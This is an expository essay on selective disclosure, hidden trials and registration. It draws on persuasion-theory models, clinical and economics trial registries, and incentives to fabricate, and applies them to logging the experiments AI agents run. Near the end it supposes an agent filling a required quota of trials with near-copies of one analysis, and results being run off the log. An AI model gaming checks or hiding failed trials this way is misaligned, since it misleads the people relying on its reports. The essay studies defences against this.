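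*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) builds the remedy into an agent that looks for unexpected behaviour in other AI models. When the agent first tests a hypothesis, it fixes the statistical test before generating any questions for the target model. A separate call to a language model then writes the questions without access to earlier results, and does not repeat any question already used for that hypothesis. Differently worded questions can still be nearly the same, so this ensures less independence than recruiting new survey respondents would.

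New questions are easy to generate, but new patients or another year of share prices may be impossible to get. The usual substitute for new data is to hold back part of the existing data, which makes the test weaker. If the full dataset gives an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, half of it gives about 55%. A success on that half is still good evidence, putting belief in the claim at 0.92, but almost half of true claims fail the test.

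Testing on fresh data also doesn't help if the sender can repeat the test in private, or if twenty agents each run it once and the receiver sees only the best result. To prevent this, someone other than the sender has to release the data once, to one named recipient, or run the test themselves, as a leaderboard's host does.

### When the number of hidden trials is random

The example treats the share of searchers as fixed, but a sender decides whether to search partly based on what the receiver will believe. Two recent models include this decision. In both, the receiver does not know how many extra trials the sender can run. The sender can also design each experiment freely, including one that settles the question for certain.

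In Dai, Fudenberg and Pei's *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, the sender begins with a public experiment, whose design and outcome both parties see. He then learns how many more experiments he can run, a number drawn at random. He runs as many of these as he wants in private and shows whichever outcomes he likes. This closely resembles a log with gaps, where the public experiment is the logged run. The paper compares his payoff with his commitment payoff, which is what he would get if he could bind himself to run one experiment, publish the outcome and do nothing else.

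Suppose a funder can give a sender no grant, a medium grant or a large grant, which are worth 0, 2 and 3 to him. Her belief in his claim starts at 1/4, and she gives the medium grant if it reaches 1/3 and the large one if it reaches 2/3. If he could bind himself, he would choose an experiment that a true claim always passes and a false claim passes two-thirds of the time. A pass would raise her belief to exactly 1/3. Counting both passes and failures, he would earn 1.5 on average.

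If the researcher could also run experiments in private, he would run a conclusive one after passing the public test and show it only if it proved the claim, turning a medium grant into a large one. The funder would foresee this. If he showed her only the public result, she would suspect that a conclusive test had failed, and her belief in the claim would drop below 1/3. He would have to offer stronger public evidence from the start, and would earn less.

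Dai, Fudenberg and Pei call a belief non-credible if the sender could gain in this way by revealing more. Their main theorem covers settings where the sender always prefers a higher action and the receiver prefers a higher action when the state is better. If the sender's best public experiment never leads to a non-credible belief, he can get his commitment payoff whatever the distribution of hidden trials. If it sometimes does, then under some distributions he falls short of that payoff by a definite amount in every equilibrium. This happens when the receiver's uncertainty is spread over many possible numbers of trials. If she is almost sure of the number, even a large one, some equilibrium gives him nearly all of his commitment payoff.

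A log that catches most trials can therefore be nearly as good for the sender as a perfect one, provided it leaves the receiver almost certain how many trials he could have hidden. But if, for every number, there is some chance, however small, that he could have hidden more trials than that, another equilibrium also exists. In it, the receiver accepts only proof, so the sender reveals the truth in the public experiment. The funder then learns everything, and the sender earns only 0.75. These theorems are about the sender's payoff, and the receiver can benefit from the suspicion that lowers it.

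Yes-or-no decisions are less vulnerable to hidden trials. The sender's best public experiment either proves the claim false or persuades the receiver just enough to accept it, and a hidden trial can't help the sender in either case. This isn't true of an ordinary significance test. In the example with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a failed trial still leaves a 0.17 probability that the claim is true, so the sender has good reason to try again in private.

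Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, remove the public experiment, so that every trial is private. The sender can always run at least one trial, and the receiver knows only the probability of each possible number of trials he can run. They prove that the sender can still get his commitment payoff in some equilibrium if the receiver has a response that, whatever the truth, he likes no better than any action she would take under commitment. Such a response always exists when the sender cares only about the receiver's action.

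They illustrate this with a buyer who initially thinks a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and adopts it if her belief that it is good reaches 3/4. The seller repeats one experiment as often as he can and shows her a success if he gets one. After each trial, there is a fixed probability that he can run no more. A good product always succeeds, so the experiment has to be strict enough that a bad product has exactly a one-third chance of succeeding at least once across all the repeats.

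| Average number of trials | Chance that a bad product passes one trial | Belief after one success if there were no repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 4.8% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.995 |

In every row, the buyer's true belief after a success is 0.75, because she allows for the repeats. This resembles the Bonferroni correction, but uses an average number of trials instead of a known count. A log that reduced the average number of hidden trials from 100 to 2 would let the seller use a much less demanding experiment and persuade her just as often.

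The correction works only if she has the right distribution. If she thinks the average is two trials when it is ten, she adopts a product that is good with probability 0.58 and loses money on average. Even when she is right, she only breaks even, like the receiver in Brocas and Carrillo's model.

Felgenhauer and Schulte conclude that persuasion is impossible when hidden trials are free. Both models avoid this result because they let the sender choose how accurate a trial is. Arieli and Stewart's sender can design a stricter experiment, and Dai, Fudenberg and Pei's can design a conclusive one.

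The two papers reach different conclusions about the funder because they make different assumptions about how she responds to unexpected disclosures. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem allows her to respond to any such disclosure with the worst possible belief, even if it contains proof that the claim is true. That threat discourages the sender from running the conclusive experiment. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei require her to accept any proof she sees, which seems more realistic. When Arieli and Stewart impose a similar requirement, they must also assume that the beliefs are credible.

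A tamper-evident log that stops early is another partial record. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) models a sender who must show every result before the last one he discloses but can hide any that came later. Lou's example is a professor who wants a raise from a dean. If all his experiments were public, the professor would choose an experiment that bad research passes three times in eight. When he can hide later experiments, the dean discounts that evidence, so the professor does best with an experiment that bad research passes only once in sixteen, and the dean ends up better informed than if every experiment were public.

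### Not knowing how much data there is

A sender can also delete observations from a dataset. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) studies a sender with a large dataset who can drop any observations but can't invent them. The receiver does not know how many observations the sender started with.

In one example, a researcher wants to show that a forecasting algorithm is good. A good algorithm correctly predicts a dry day in 60% of cases and gives a false alarm of rain in 10%. For a bad one, the figures are 40% and 30%, so 900 forecasts include 360 correct dry days and 270 false alarms. If he drops 210 of the false alarms and 90 of the other forecasts, but keeps all 360 correct dry days, the remaining 600 forecasts look exactly like a good algorithm's.

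Such a dataset contains no sign of the deletions, so the receiver has to judge it by its size. Gao calculates the receiver's beliefs when good and bad algorithms are equally likely and most senders have about half of the largest possible dataset. If the disclosed data look good and amount to at least two-thirds of that maximum, the receiver is certain that the algorithm is good, because a bad one could not have supplied so many suitable forecasts. At half the maximum, she puts the probability that it is good at 0.57. Below a third, she puts it at 0.31, which is lower than the 0.5 she started with. An honest sender with a good algorithm but little data is worse off than he would be if the receiver knew how much data he had.

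If she does know how many observations there were, the deception fails completely and she learns the truth, so a log that recorded only that number would be enough. A guarantee that the sender had shown her more than two-thirds of his data would also work, because he has to drop at least a third to imitate a good algorithm. In general, if the most telling outcome is r times as common under the better state, she has to see more than 1/r of the data. That share rises as the algorithms become more alike, and if they differ by at most 5% on every outcome, she has to see more than 95%.

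### How complete the record has to be

How sure a reader must be before accepting a claim based on a single logged success depends on how much harm a mistake would do her. If wrongly accepting a claim does her nine times as much harm as rightly accepting one does her good, she needs to be at least 90% sure the claim is true. The table gives the largest share of senders who can be searching off the record before her confidence falls below the level she needs. It assumes that true and false claims are equally common, that a true claim passes an honest trial 80% of the time, and that searchers can keep running trials without limit.

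| Cost of a wrong acceptance, relative to the gain from a right one | Belief needed | Largest share of searchers, 5% test | Largest share of searchers, 0.1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 41% | 44% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 24% | 28% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 4% | 9% |
| 99 | 0.99 | Not possible | 0.7% |

A company choosing between two similar advertisements could rely on a log that misses a fair number of trials. A regulator who would do great harm by approving a useless drug needs to be confident that fewer than one sender in a hundred is running unrecorded trials, and none of the logging tools tested so far can establish that. When the stakes are high, a stricter test does little to help, because senders who run unrecorded trials can pass it too.

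The sender's stake also affects how many senders run hidden trials. In the worked example, twenty hidden trials raise a sender's chance of having a success to show from about 43% to 82%. If the receiver accepts on one success, those trials are worth about 40% of the sender's stake, or $400 when he stands to gain $1,000 and $400,000 when he stands to gain $1 million. A spare laptop to run them on costs the same in both cases. A log that is complete enough for minor claims can therefore be inadequate for major ones, even with the same software.

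When both stakes are high, requiring fresh data may be easier than closing every gap in the log. Two consecutive logged successes, each on new data the sender could not try out beforehand, would give the receiver a belief of 0.996, even if every sender had searched.

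## Trial registries and the cost of being watched

Medical researchers tried to make trials countable long before AI agents could run experiments. Since 2000, researchers have been able to register clinical trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry run by the US National Institutes of Health. Each entry describes the study's design and its primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment works. Readers can look for registered trials that never led to a paper and check whether a paper reports the outcome its authors chose in advance.

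Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large heart disease trials from before and after the change. The trials tested drugs or dietary supplements, and the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded all of them. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none were registered before publication, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 later trials were registered, and only 2 (8%) found a benefit.

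Kaplan and Irvin suggest that the earlier investigators could measure many outcomes and report the best one. The later trials give this some support, because 12 of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If investigators had been free to choose which outcome to report, about half of these trials could have reported a success, nearly the same proportion as before 2000.

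If that is the explanation, registration worked by limiting how many results researchers could choose from in each trial, rather than by revealing hidden trials. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz cites the comparison as evidence that registries reduced publication bias, the tendency of unfavourable studies to stay unpublished. But Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because researchers publish nearly all of them, so their figures have little bearing on that problem.

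Every trial after 2000 was registered and no earlier trial was, so anything else that changed around that time could also explain the drop. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show causation. They do rule out tougher comparison treatments as the reason, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.

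In their list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had an intermediate primary outcome, such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Intermediate outcomes are easier to improve than survival, but the shift away from them can't account for the drop in successes, because successes also fell among the trials that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

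The registered trials also weren't a clean test of committing to a plan in advance, because 18 of the 25 received their first funding before the registry opened in 2000. Their investigators registered before publishing but could not have registered before they began planning. A late entry is still useful if nobody has seen the results yet.

### Registering late, or not at all

The American Economic Association opened a registry in 2013 for randomised trials, experiments that assign people to a treatment by chance. Abrams, Libgober and List (2020), in *Research Registries*, found that economists leave more than 90% of such trials unregistered. The registry included about half of the trials in leading journals, 8% of those in a broad series of working papers, and none of those in the journal *Experimental Economics*. Of 1,792 registered trials that began after the start of 2014, 47% were registered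 before the intervention began, 30% while it was under way, and the rest after it had ended.

Some of the delay looks deliberate. Ninety-eight researchers registered several trials late, on dates more than three months apart, so they knew about the registry by the second date. Waiting is attractive because it lets researchers see a trial's result before deciding whether to register it.

The entries were often vague. A typical outcome was about as precise as "number of fruits consumed", with no time period or location. Abrams and colleagues found working papers for 119 of the 300 preregistered trials they sampled. Roughly a quarter of those papers added a primary outcome that the entry had not listed, and about a quarter left out one that it had. Of the trials that had ended by 2018, only 21% had posted results or linked to a paper by the following April.

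Medical registries have similar gaps, even where the law requires reporting. Abrams and colleagues cite a study of 13,327 trials that were probably legally required to post their results within a year, and only 13.4% did so.

Abrams and colleagues use a model to show that a ban on late registration could increase the number of trials in the registry rather than reduce it. Registering early signals that a researcher is confident in a hypothesis, but under the present rules even a confident researcher may prefer to wait, and some of those who wait get a poor result and never register. If they could not register late, more of them would register at the outset, including those whose trials later fail. In several versions of the model that match the actual registration figures, a ban increases the total number of registered trials. It could also discourage some experiments, because registering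 takes effort.

They also propose linking the registry to ethics review. Most experiments on people need approval from a review board before they start, so the boards already have a list of planned experiments that does not depend on what researchers later choose to report. An AI agent that reanalyses a dataset usually needs no approval, and the nearest equivalent to a review board is whoever supplies the data or the machine.

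Automatic logging removes the effort of making an entry and the option to delay it, the two problems that seem to have hurt the economists' registry most. Wong's control program, for instance, registered each trial before anyone knew its result. But this covers only trials run through such a program, and an operator can still wait to see a result before deciding whether to use the program.

### Registering a trial that costs a dollar

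The economists Horton, Filippas and Manning raise a more basic objection to registering experiments on AI models. They argue that registration makes sense when experiments are expensive, but that when one costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because registration supplies the friction that cost no longer does. Researchers who combine existing studies into a meta-analysis can also redo their analysis at almost no expense, yet their field has widely endorsed a registry, PROSPERO.

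Endorsement doesn't show that a registry works, and this one adds effort in the wrong place, because filling in the form takes time once but running more trials beforehand takes no extra work. Vaccaro acknowledges that a researcher could explore widely and then register only the version that worked. To prevent this, the proposed form asks about earlier attempts. It also asks for a statement that data collection has not begun. A false statement would at least leave a record that somebody could later compare with the raw outputs. Even so, the form helps much more with researchers who are careless about their search than with those who want to hide it.

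The evidence from human research is also mixed. Among the studies that Maziarz reviews, one found that in about half of preregistered psychology experiments, researchers did not report every hypothesis they had planned to test. Another found less p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant) in economists' field experiments when the registration included a detailed analysis plan.

Maziarz thinks even perfect registration would not be enough. Journals reward results that contradict earlier ones, and results often depend on small design choices. A team can therefore register an unusual design because it expects an unusual answer, a practice Maziarz calls pre-hacking. Each study would follow its plan exactly, but the published findings would still conflict. Vaccaro's 2,430 versions of the anchoring experiment suggest that agents would make such designs easy to find. Pre-hacking is a weaker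 objection to a registry meant to count trials, because a reader who can see every registered design can compare the conflicting ones.

### Why a watched company stops testing

The problem so far has been that researchers avoid being watched. A party that can't avoid it may test less. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a company with a product on the market and a regulator who must decide, at a fixed deadline, whether to keep it there or withdraw it. Both would keep a product they knew to be safe and withdraw one they knew to be unsafe, but they differ in how much risk they accept when they aren't sure.

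The regulator and the company each have a safety standard, the lowest probability of safety at which they would keep the product. A regulator with a standard of 0.6 thinks that keeping an unsafe product is 1.5 times as bad as withdrawing a safe one (0.6/0.4). A company with a standard of 0.1 thinks it is one-ninth as bad (0.1/0.9). Their conflict of interest grows as their standards get further apart.

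Testing costs nothing and can continue until the deadline, T. At any moment it may produce a decisive result, which settles whether the product is safe. Decisive results arrive at rate λ1 if the product is safe and at a lower rate, λ0, if it is unsafe, so a long wait without one is mild evidence that the product is unsafe. Herresthal tracks this with the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the believed probability that the product is safe. The log-odds start at ln(q0/(1 − q0)), where q0 is the initial belief, and fall by λ1 − λ0 per unit of time until a decisive result arrives.

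Suppose that the regulator sees all the testing and that her initial belief is above her standard, s_DM. For a while the company risks nothing by testing, because she would keep the product even if nothing decisive turned up. Without a decisive result, her belief falls to her standard at time

t* = [log-odds(q0) − log-odds(s_DM)]/(λ1 − λ0).

With q0 = 0.8, s_DM = 0.6, λ1 = 2 per year, λ0 = 1 per year and a deadline of T = 2 years, the log-odds of q0 and s_DM are ln 4 ≈ 1.386 and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405, so t* is about 0.98 years.

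The company must then either stop or continue to the deadline. If it stops, the regulator keeps the product. If it continues, she will withdraw any unsafe product, because she will see either decisive bad news or nothing, and seeing nothing is now enough to make her withdraw it. But 13% of safe products would also show nothing decisive in the remaining 1.02 years, and she would withdraw those too. Since the product is safe with probability 0.6, continuing leads her to withdraw an unsafe product with probability 0.4 and a safe one with probability 0.078.

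A company with a standard of 0.1 values the first at 0.4/9 ≈ 0.044, which is less than 0.078, so it stops. The general condition for stopping is that its standard, s_A, satisfies

log-odds(s_A) ≤ log-odds(s_DM) − λ1(T − t*).

Here the right-hand side is −1.63, which corresponds to a standard of about 0.16. A company with a lower standard stops at 0.98 years, and one with a higher standard tests for the full two years.

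If nobody watches, the same company has no reason to stop, so it tests until the deadline. It reports only decisive bad news, because it wants to withdraw a product it knows to be unsafe, and otherwise stays silent. The regulator knows that silence may mean the company found nothing, and she would prefer to withdraw the product in that case. But silence much more often means that the product passed, so it raises her belief that the product is safe to 0.97, and she keeps the product.

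The table below shows the results per 100 products, of which 80 are safe. The last column counts each safe product withdrawn as 1 and each unsafe product kept as 1.5, in line with the regulator's standard.

| Testing | Company's standard | Years of testing without a decisive result | Unsafe products kept | Safe products withdrawn | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched | 0.1 | 0.98 | 7.5 | 0 | 11.3 |
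| Watched | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Unwatched | 0.1 or 0.3 | 2 | 2.7 | 0 | 4.1 |

Watching therefore helps the regulator when the conflict is small and hurts her when it is large. If the company's standard is 0.3, it tests to the end whether or not she watches, and secrecy only lets it hide the inconclusive searches. If its standard is 0.1, secrecy leads it to test for an extra year, and the regulator gains more from the additional bad news than she loses by not seeing the inconclusive searches. The company is also better off in this case. If its standard is above 0.35, watching makes no difference, because the company would agree to withdraw the product after two years without a decisive result.

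These figures assume that the regulator leaves the product on the market when the company reports nothing. In another equilibrium, she withdraws the product unless she sees evidence for it. The company then tests exactly as it would if she were watching, and secrecy neither helps nor harms her.

Herresthal finds that a regulator can do better by seeing a company's complete record with some fixed probability than by always or never seeing it. Chance determines whether she sees it after the testing is over. The best probability is just low enough to keep the company testing. For a standard of 0.1, it is 46%, and the regulator's loss falls to 2.9. For a standard of 0.05, it is only 19%, because the company has more to fear from the record and will keep testing only if the regulator is less likely to see it. A tamper-evident log would suit such a scheme if the receiver could commit to leaving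 the logs not selected unopened.

In the main model, watching can hurt the regulator only if she initially favours the product. If she starts out against it, a watched company has nothing to lose by testing and continues to the deadline. Most research claims also face initial doubt, since nobody accepts them until there is evidence. But Herresthal also considers evidence that accumulates gradually in both directions. A watched company may then stop as soon as the evidence meets the regulator's standard, much like Brocas and Carrillo's sender, so watching can hurt even a regulator who began as a sceptic.

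Researchers could react the same way. If a journal required a record of every experiment, an author whose first few experiments supported a hypothesis might not run another, in case it cast just enough doubt for the editor to reject the paper. Without that requirement, the same author might run it and drop the paper if the hypothesis clearly failed.

### Why free hidden trials are harmless here

In Felgenhauer and Schulte's model, free hidden trials make persuasion impossible, while in Herresthal's they can benefit everyone. The main reason is that Herresthal's company prefers to withdraw a product it knows to be unsafe, so the regulator can learn from its silence. Felgenhauer and Schulte's sender wants approval whether or not his claim is true, so the receiver learns nothing from his silence about failures. Herresthal notes that secrecy would lose its advantage if the company never wanted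 a withdrawal. A company whose product the regulator already favoured would then not test at all, whether or not it was observed.

The deadline matters here because the two parties conflict only when time can run out before a decisive result arrives. With unlimited free tests, the company would eventually learn the truth, and both would then agree on what to do. Unlimited free testing is therefore ideal for a sender who cares about the truth, although it prevents persuasion by one who doesn't.

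In Herresthal's main model, the company must also show either its whole record or nothing, whereas Felgenhauer and Schulte's sender can choose which favourable results to show.

In theory, secrecy helps even if the sender has only a slight preference for the truth. A company with a standard of 0.001 would still report decisive bad news, because testing and reporting cost it nothing. In practice, a small fee for each test or the prospect of a lawsuit could easily outweigh such a weak preference. A receiver considering private testing should therefore ask what the sender would lose by being wrong. Kuaishou would lose a lot because it relies on its own agents' results, while an author paid per publication might lose very little.

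### Secrecy as a source of suspicion

Private testing can improve the evidence even when the sender doesn't care about the truth, if he can design his own experiments. In Felgenhauer and Loerke's model, he runs one experiment whether or not the receiver is watching, but in private he has to choose a stricter one. In public, he picks an experiment that only just convinces her. If her belief starts at 0.5 and must reach 0.875, true claims always pass this experiment, and so does one false claim in seven.

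If he experimented in private, she would not trust a pass on such a lenient test, because he could have repeated it after a failure. He therefore has to choose a test that isn't worth repeating. If each experiment costs 1% of what he stands to gain, he chooses a test that a false claim passes 1% of the time. After a failure, another attempt would on average only recover its cost, so he stops. A pass then raises her belief to 0.99, compared with 0.875 in public. He persuades her slightly less often, 50.5% of the time instead of 57%.

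This also explains why her decisions improve as his stake rises. A larger stake makes a retry more tempting, so only a stricter test is credible. When an agent's trial costs ten cents and the stake is $10,000, the test would have to pass at most one in 100,000 false claims while still passing every true one. Few datasets allow a test that good, so for cheap analyses the result is mostly theoretical and gives little reason to do without a log.

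A receiver's suspicion can also make evidence worth reading. In Felgenhauer's paper on costly verification, communication breaks down when experiments are public. The sender would choose a design that only just convinces the receiver, so she would gain nothing from the effort of reading it. If she doesn't read it, he could just as well submit a meaningless experiment, so she ignores him. When experiments are private, she can treat an unexpected design as a sign that he is hiding failures and refuse to accept it. This can force him to use a design that is good enough to be worth the effort of reading.

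Both results depend on a receiver who can't commit to a rule in advance. She accepts any evidence that is just enough to convince her, and only her suspicion of hidden failures makes her stricter. Felgenhauer shows that persuasion is also possible when trials are public if she can announce a strict rule and keep to it. A journal can publish such a rule, and a program that screens submissions can apply it without exceptions, so the argument for secrecy is much weaker for these receivers.

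*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) reaches an even stronger conclusion, that transparency never helps the receiver and often harms her. The sender would like to promise not to gather any evidence, and he can keep that promise if the receiver can observe him. When she can't, and information is not too expensive, he is tempted to gather it in secret, and she benefits from what he then discloses. Henry's sender also does more research in secret, but according to Lou he does so to counteract the receiver's inference that his disclosure is selective.

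Work on medical trials suggests the same. Herresthal describes two papers by Dahm, González and Porteiro. In the first, a compulsory trial registry combined with a voluntary database of results brings full transparency but reduces investment in research. In the second, some firms stop running trials when monitoring becomes stricter, so imperfect enforcement can be the best policy.

### From selection to fabrication

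Limiting trials can also lead researchers to fabricate results. In Felgenhauer's example, a researcher fakes a result once preregistration allows him only one trial. The claim he is testing is true with probability one half, and each trial is right 80% of the time. Publishing a true claim is worth 1 to him, and publishing a false one is worth 0.7. Running a trial reduces his payoff by 0.15, and faking one reduces it by 0.75. The journal gains 1 from publishing a true claim and loses 1 from publishing a false one, and Felgenhauer calls its average gain the publication quality.

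Without preregistration, quality is 0.204 when the experimenter runs up to four trials. With a single trial, it would rise to 0.3 if he reported the result honestly, but he fakes a result whenever the trial fails, so quality falls to zero.

Faking gains him only 0.01 on average. If it cost slightly more than 0.76 instead of 0.75, he would accept the failure and preregistration would work as intended. The same would happen if he cared a little more about being right and valued a false publication at 0.68 instead of 0.7. Signed execution records raise the cost of faking, so they might be enough to prevent the switch, at least for experiments that take substantial computing to imitate.

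The effect on a field depends on how many researchers are like him. Suppose that everyone now tries up to four times, and that preregistration turns some of them into fakers and the rest into honest researchers who run one trial each. Average quality would improve as long as fewer than 32% became fakers.

The risk is even smaller when trials cost little. If a trial in this example cost less than 0.14, the researcher would, without preregistration, keep searching until he had a success. The quality would already be zero, so a switch to faking couldn't lower it. An agent's trials usually cost a tiny fraction of the stake, so Felgenhauer's warning is most relevant to long training runs and experiments on people, and much less relevant to regressions that an agent can repeat in seconds.

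### Ordering a number of trials

A sender who stops early harms the receiver only if the receiver can't make him continue. If Herresthal's regulator could order the company with a standard of 0.1 to test for the full two years while she watched, her loss would fall from 11.3 to 1.5, less than under secrecy or random audits. Drug regulators often can't do this. Herresthal notes that companies frequently fail to carry out the follow-up studies regulators request, and that critics think regulators lack the power to enforce these requests.

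Ordering a set number of trials is much easier with an AI agent. Its operator can put the number in the instructions, the agent has no career to protect by stopping early, and another hundred analyses may cost less than a dollar. If the receiver employs the agent herself, she can give the order directly. If an author employs it, a journal can refuse any claim whose log contains fewer trials than the journal requires.

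Even a small required number of trials can be effective. Suppose each trial is right seven times in eight, and a receiver accepts a claim when favourable results outnumber unfavourable ones. If a watched sender can stop whenever he likes, one false claim in seven gets through. If he has to run exactly five trials, which cost fifty cents at ten cents each, only 1.6% of false claims get through, and 98.4% of true ones do. If five is only a minimum and he may continue afterwards, 1.8% of false claims get through.

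The requirement has to cover the content of the trials as well as their number. An agent that chooses its own trials could fill the quota with near-copies of a single analysis. If all five trials always gave the same answer, one false claim in eight would pass, almost as many as without a quota. A receiver can prevent this by specifying the analyses herself, or by having someone with no stake in the result choose them before the agent opens the data.

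An order also can't control trials run outside the log, so an author could still run the required analyses privately first and log them only if they came out well. The order is most useful when the receiver controls the data or the machine, because she can then make sure she sees the first run.
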